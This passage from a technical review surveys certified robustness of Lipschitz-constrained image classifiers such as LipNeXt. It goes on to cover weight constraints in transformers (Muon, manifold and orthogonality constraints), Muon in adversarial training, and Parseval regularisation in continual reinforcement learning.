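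| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 | 41.2 |

LipNeXt leads BRONet trained without generated images by 7.7 points in clean accuracy and 3.6 in CRA. It leads BRONet trained with generated images by only half a point in CRA, and has 23 times as many parameters. Nobody has yet published a LipNeXt trained on generated ImageNet images, which might do better than either model.

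Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt models for radii of 36/255 and 1, raising the target radius during training to 1.5 times the test radius. At radius 1, the largest model had 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% CRA, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for LiResNet. Training for the larger radius lowered LipNeXt's clean accuracy by 16 points, from 57.0% to 41.0%. Pairing the 57.0% clean accuracy with the 22.4% CRA would be misleading because they come from different models.

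At radius 1, clean accuracy also rose much more than CRA, by 22 points compared with 8. LiResNet could certify three quarters of its correct predictions, and LipNeXt a little over half. A larger model can evidently recognise many more images without placing them far from a decision boundary.

Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt at radius 1 on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes to test the effect of size. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then CRA, in per cent.

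| Width, with 32 blocks | Result | Depth, with 2,048 channels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5 / 22.9 | 8 | 30.7 / 22.4 |
| 1,456 | 43.5 / 24.5 | 16 | 43.5 / 24.7 |
| 2,048 | 45.8 / 26.2 | 32 | 45.8 / 26.2 |
| 2,896 | 48.5 / 28.2 | 64 | 47.0 / 26.9 |
| 4,096 | 51.7 / 30.0 | 128 | 47.5 / 26.8 |

Each increase in width doubled the number of parameters and added between 1.6 and 2.0 points of CRA, with no sign that the gains were shrinking. Adding depth stopped helping at about 64 blocks. Networks with eight blocks did badly, perhaps because a shift moves information by only one position per block. With the number of parameters held at a billion, 32 blocks worked best, though CRA varied only from 28.6% to 30.0% between 8 and 128 blocks.

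On the full dataset, doubling the model from 1 to 2 billion parameters added 1.1 points of clean accuracy and 0.9 points of CRA at a radius of 36/255. At that rate, closing the remaining 21-point gap to an ordinary network would take about twenty more doublings, or a millionfold increase in size. A single doubling is weak evidence for this projection, but increasing size alone does not look like a practical way to close the gap.

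### More data and generated images

Small datasets limit the benefit of enlarging constrained networks. Increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.5% to 85.0%, but lowered its certified robust accuracy (CRA) at a radius of 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Even larger models gained clean accuracy and lost CRA, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

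Images from diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, relieve this shortage. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt with 256 million parameters and 4 million of these images reached 88.2% clean accuracy and 79.2% CRA at 36/255. With 512 million parameters it reached 92.7% and 81.7%. Ordinary networks get about 96%, so most of the gap in clean accuracy has closed. On CIFAR-100 the same design reached 63.6% and 55.2%, about 17 points behind ordinary networks in clean accuracy.

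The gain depends on how many generated images are used and how they are mixed with real ones in training. In 2023, a million generated images raised LiResNet's CRA by 3.2 points on both CIFAR datasets. Lai and colleagues later used three generated images for every real one on CIFAR, drawing on 4 million for CIFAR-10, where LiResNet's CRA rose from 69.8% to 78.1%. On ImageNet they generated 2 million images and trained on equal numbers of real and generated ones, which added about three points to the clean accuracy and CRA of both LiResNet and BRONet.

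Generated images seem to improve CRA much less than real ones. Prach and Lampert estimate that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points of CRA. At that rate, 4 million extra images, which make the dataset 81 times as large, would add about 32 points. LiResNet gained eight points from that many generated images. Brau and colleagues expect that adding data will not work indefinitely, because the gain is logarithmic and each further point needs more images than the last.

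### The law of robustness

Theory gives a reason to expect robust networks to be large. As Hu and colleagues summarise it, Bubeck and Sellke proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) that learning a smooth function takes about d times as many parameters as learning one that need not be smooth, where d is the number of input dimensions. If fitting n training images takes about n parameters, fitting them smoothly takes about n × d, which is 154 million for CIFAR-10 and 193 billion for ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is about a hundred times the size of the largest LipNeXt.

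These figures are crude, because photographs vary in far fewer directions than they have pixel values, which would lower the requirement. The law also sets only a minimum size, so a network that meets it need not be robust. On Tiny-ImageNet, a network of SLL layers, a residual design related to AOL and CPL, had 1.1 billion parameters by Hu and colleagues' count and reached 32.1% clean accuracy and 23.2% CRA at 36/255. A LipNeXt with 64 million parameters reached 42.5% and 32.0%. Adding parameters helps only if the design can still train well at the larger size, and earlier constrained networks stopped improving long before they reached a billion parameters.

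## Weight constraints in language models and reinforcement learning, 2024 to 2026

A strict Lipschitz limit lowers the clean accuracy of image classifiers, and it has lowered the accuracy of language models much more. Looser limits on the size of the weights have slightly improved language models. In reinforcement learning, where small networks must keep learning new tasks, Parseval regularisation has raised performance.

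### Transformers with a Lipschitz bound

A transformer, the network design behind language models, represents each token (a word or part of one) as a vector. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from each vector. It then gives each token a weighted average of all the values:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V.

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in a query. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Larger keys make the weights more sensitive to a change in a query, and larger values make the output more sensitive to the weights. Nothing limits the size of either, so the layer has no finite Lipschitz constant.

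Suppose there are two tokens, each a single number, and the query, key and value all equal the token itself. If the first token is 0 and the second is x, the derivative of the first token's output with respect to that token is ½ + x²/4, which is 25.5 at x = 10 and 2,500.5 at x = 100.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, made four changes to give the whole network a finite bound:

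1. They divided the scores by d instead of √d. If the average squared entry of every query, key and value is at most 1, no score exceeds 1 and the attention formula is 1-Lipschitz. They also divided the layer's output by 3, because each input affects the queries, keys and values at once.
2. They replaced each residual sum with a weighted average, as Parseval networks do. With N residual connections, the new block has weight 1/N.
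3. They removed layer normalisation, which divides a vector by its own size and so can greatly enlarge a change in a very small vector. They also replaced the activation with GELU divided by its steepest slope, 1.1289.
4. After every training step, they limited the norm of each weight matrix to a chosen cap.

The bounds measure a change by the root mean square of its entries for each token, taking the largest value over all tokens, so they are not comparable with the l2 constants of image classifiers. The table shows results for models with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. Accuracy is the share of next tokens in held-out text that the model predicted correctly.

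| Model | Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens (billions) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified baseline | None | None | 0.7 | 39.4 |
| Modified | None | None | 0.7 | Training diverged |
| Modified | 1 | 10 | 0.7 | 21.2 |
| Modified | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 | 36.5 |
| Modified | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 | 39.5 |

Matching the baseline required a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. The model has 24 residual connections, so the bound grows by an average factor of about 10¹¹ per connection. A bound this large is useless for certifying robustness, since a margin of 10 would guarantee a radius of only about 10⁻²⁶³. The bound is probably very loose. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation was 160 in this model and 148,480 in the baseline, though small activations do not prove that the slopes are small.

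A small transformer trained on Shakespeare's text showed no such drop. With a bound below 2, it reached a validation loss of 1.29, against 1.47 for a larger published baseline that trained for longer. Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned, and the two models were trained with different optimisers.

### Muon and its limit on the weights

The constrained models used Muon, an optimiser that has become popular for large language models. According to *When Is Muon Optimal?* (2026), Muon matched the performance of AdamW, the usual choice, with about 52% of the training compute in scaling experiments.

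Muon keeps a running total of recent gradients for each weight matrix, M = UΣVᵀ, and uses UVᵀ instead of M for the update. This makes all the nonzero singular values of the update about 1, so the weights move as far in directions with weak gradients as in directions with strong ones. Muon approximates UVᵀ using only matrix multiplications, much as the Björck-Bowie iteration does.

This makes the update orthogonal, but not the weights. If W starts as the identity and 100 updates each add 0.01 times the identity, W ends as twice the identity, with all singular values equal to 2.

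Weight decay limits how large the singular values of a weight matrix can grow under Muon. With learning rate η and decay coefficient λ, one step takes a singular value w to at most (1 − ηλ)w + η. The shrinkage balances the growth at w = 1/λ, so no singular value can grow past it. Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, proved that Muon with weight decay implicitly minimises the loss subject to a spectral norm of at most 1/λ. Weights that start outside this limit approach it exponentially fast, and weights within it stay there.

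The limit only caps the singular values, whereas orthogonality fixes them all at 1. With λ = 0.1, a layer may have singular values of 10 and 0.001, so it can stretch one direction tenfold and shrink another to almost nothing.

Newhouse and colleagues compared ways to limit the weights across about 2,400 training runs. They trained small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 in about 1,600 runs and transformers with 2 million parameters on Shakespeare in the other 800. They varied the optimiser, the learning rate and the type and strength of the limit, then kept the lowest validation loss at each level of the Lipschitz bound. Muon reached lower losses at lower bounds than AdamW did.

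With Muon on CIFAR-10, methods that only cap the singular values came within one percentage point of the accuracy of ordinary weight decay. Pushing all singular values towards the same number, as Parseval training does, lowered accuracy by one to four points. The spectral soft cap, one of the capping methods, first changes each singular value s to t = s − αs³, then changes t to t + αt³. With α = 0.1, it lowers a singular value of 1 to 0.973 and barely changes one of 0.1, whereas the Parseval update would raise the smaller value.

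The smaller bounds also came with some robustness. Two CIFAR-10 networks both had about 45% clean accuracy, but one had a bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8. As adversarial l2 perturbations grew larger, the first network's accuracy fell much more slowly.

### Keeping the weights on a manifold

Other researchers have constrained the weights as well as the updates. Thinking Machines' *Modular Manifolds* (2025) proposed manifold Muon, which keeps each weight matrix on the Stiefel manifold. This was meant to make layers more predictable and Lipschitz guarantees easier to obtain. In Cesista's formulation, each step requires finding the tangent direction with spectral norm 1 that best aligns with the gradient. *Muon on the Stiefel Manifold Admits an Exact Closed-Form Update* (2026) gives an exact formula for such a step.

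In *Different Layers, Different Manifolds*, Yoshihara (2026) trained GPT-2 models of up to 124 million parameters. Validation loss was 3.386 without constraints, 3.368 with every matrix on the Stiefel manifold, and 3.354 when the attention layers had orthonormal weights and the other layers had perpendicular rows of any length. Swapping the last two constraints between layers made training diverge.

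Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, tested orthogonality constraints on models with 360 million to 3.1 billion parameters. The study separated the effect of fixing each row's length from the effect of making the rows perpendicular. It split the rows of each matrix into groups of d and required only rows in the same group to be perpendicular. Every row also had a learned scale, so setting d = 1 changed only how the optimiser handled length and direction.

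The optimiser takes a Muon step, removes the part that would break orthogonality, and returns the weights to the manifold using the first five terms of the Björck-Bowie series. The table gives validation loss, where lower is better.

| Constraint | 360 million | 1.3 billion | 3.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (tuned Muon) | 2.475 | 2.197 | 2.036 |
| Separate length and direction (d = 1) | 2.462 | 2.184 | 2.024 |
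| Also perpendicular in groups of 32 | 2.467 | 2.186 | 2.025 |

Handling length and direction separately helped at every size, but making the rows perpendicular gave no further benefit. At 360 million parameters, using groups of 32 hurt performance by the equivalent of about 5% more training steps. Groups of 128 or more did worse still, and manifold Muon trailed d = 1 by 0.023 to 0.142 in every test. Adding a learned symmetric factor, which restores the free parameters that orthogonality removes, recovered most of the lost performance at moderate group sizes but did not reliably beat d = 1.

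Groups of 32 improved the conditioning of the weights, the usual argument for orthogonality, but the loss rose. The median ratio of largest to smallest singular value within a group fell from 1.54 to 1.30. Hu and colleagues did not reproduce Yoshihara's experiment, but neither constraint from that experiment beat d = 1 in the layers where Yoshihara had used it.

Controlling only the overall size of each matrix also seems to help. An, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training*, held either the spectral norm or the Frobenius norm of each matrix constant and beat Muon on models of 240 million to 1.2 billion parameters. When they removed most of the normalisation layers from a 330-million-parameter model, the best loss was 2.739 with a fixed spectral norm and 2.813 with Muon, which diverged at the highest learning rate. With the normalisation layers in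 place, the choice of norm hardly mattered, and they needed no weight decay.

In *Towards a Principled Muon under μP*, Zhao (2026) keeps the spectral norm of a weight matrix constant by removing from each update any component along the direction that the matrix stretches most. This works only if the learning rate is small compared with the gap between the two largest singular values, and that gap can vanish in very wide layers.

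### Muon in adversarial training

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, asked whether orthogonal updates make image classifiers more robust. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, using APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under APGD with an l∞ size of 8/255, in per cent, for networks trained against that attack. SGD is plain gradient descent with momentum, and ViT models are transformers for images.

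| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 78.6 / 45.8 | 65.2 / 39.6 | 78.0 / 43.9 |
| Wide ResNet 34-10 | 80.0 / 44.1 | 69.9 / 42.5 | 83.2 / 46.7 |
| Wide ResNet 34-20 | 76.0 / 41.1 | 73.4 / 42.6 | 82.1 / 46.6 |
| ViT-B | 64.7 / 31.0 | 17.9 / 12.1 | 60.7 / 30.4 |
| ViT-L | 70.2 / 34.3 | 17.0 / 12.9 | 60.4 / 31.8 |

On the wide networks, Muon improved both clean and robust accuracy over SGD. But the SGD baselines look weak, since the wide network of Mądry and colleagues had already scored higher than them in 2017, both on clean images and under PGD. On the image transformers, SGD was better on both measures. Robust accuracy with Muon also fell late in training. By the last epoch, the 34-10 network had gained 2.8 points of clean accuracy and lost 2.9 points of robust accuracy.

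On ImageNet, Yan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 against l∞ and l1 attacks together and tested it on 2,000 images. The model reached 56.0% clean accuracy and 22.2% accuracy under the l∞ attack when trained with SGD, compared with 48.4% and 19.0% when trained with Muon. They suspect Muon is more sensitive to the learning rate at this scale and needs further tuning.

They linked Muon's behaviour to the same ceiling of 1/λ on weight norms. With their weight decay of 0.0005, however, the ceiling is 2,000 per layer, so the norms of 34 layers could multiply to about 10¹¹². The ceiling rules out unlimited growth but is far too high to explain differences in robustness.

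### Parseval regularisation in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. When the task changes repeatedly, its network often becomes worse at learning new tasks, a problem known as plasticity loss. Chung, Cherif and colleagues (2024), in *Parseval Regularization for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, reasoned that orthogonal starting weights make a network easy to train, so keeping them near orthogonal might preserve that ability. They added the Parseval penalty to the loss for every layer except the last, with an adjustable scale s:

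λ‖WWᵀ − sI‖².

By default, the penalty uses s = 2, which pulls the singular values of the weight matrices towards √2. It lengthened training by 1.8% to 11.4% for networks with two hidden layers of 64 units.

Near-orthogonal layers might restrict the network too much for an agent to learn a complicated policy. Chung and colleagues tried three ways to restore capacity. The one they used most follows each near-orthogonal layer with a diagonal layer that multiplies each output by a learned number and adds a bias. Another multiplies all inputs by a single learned number. Both helped agents trained with the penalty and hurt agents trained without it. The third, applying the penalty only within groups of units, did not improve performance, which fell as the number of groups rose.

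The experiments with Parseval regularisation used MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as closing a drawer or pressing a button. Each agent faced ten tasks in a row, with a million steps on each, and there were 20 such sequences, each run three times. Other tests used a grid maze with a moving goal and two simulated control problems in which gravity, wind or motor strength changed. Parseval regularisation improved on the standard agent in all four environments, and by more than the alternatives did, including layer normalisation and methods that pull weights back towards their starting values. In the maze, agents using Parseval regularisation made progress on almost every task, while agents using the other methods often never reached the goal.

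The standard agent could already learn the MetaWorld tasks from scratch in a million steps. The gains therefore show that the penalty preserves the ability to learn, but they give little evidence about tasks that are hard to begin with.

Penalising only the angles between rows gave part of the benefit, and penalising only their lengths gave less. Hu and colleagues found the reverse in language models, where making the rows perpendicular added nothing. One plausible reason is that the penalty corrected a larger problem in the reinforcement-learning networks. Without it, the stable rank of their weight matrices, a measure of how many directions a layer uses, often fell below 10 out of 64. In the language models, the rows were almost as close to perpendicular as random vectors even without a constraint.

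Loss of rank is not the whole explanation. When Chung and colleagues started agents with low-rank weights on single tasks, this sometimes improved learning and sometimes harmed it. Starting with much larger weights had little effect.
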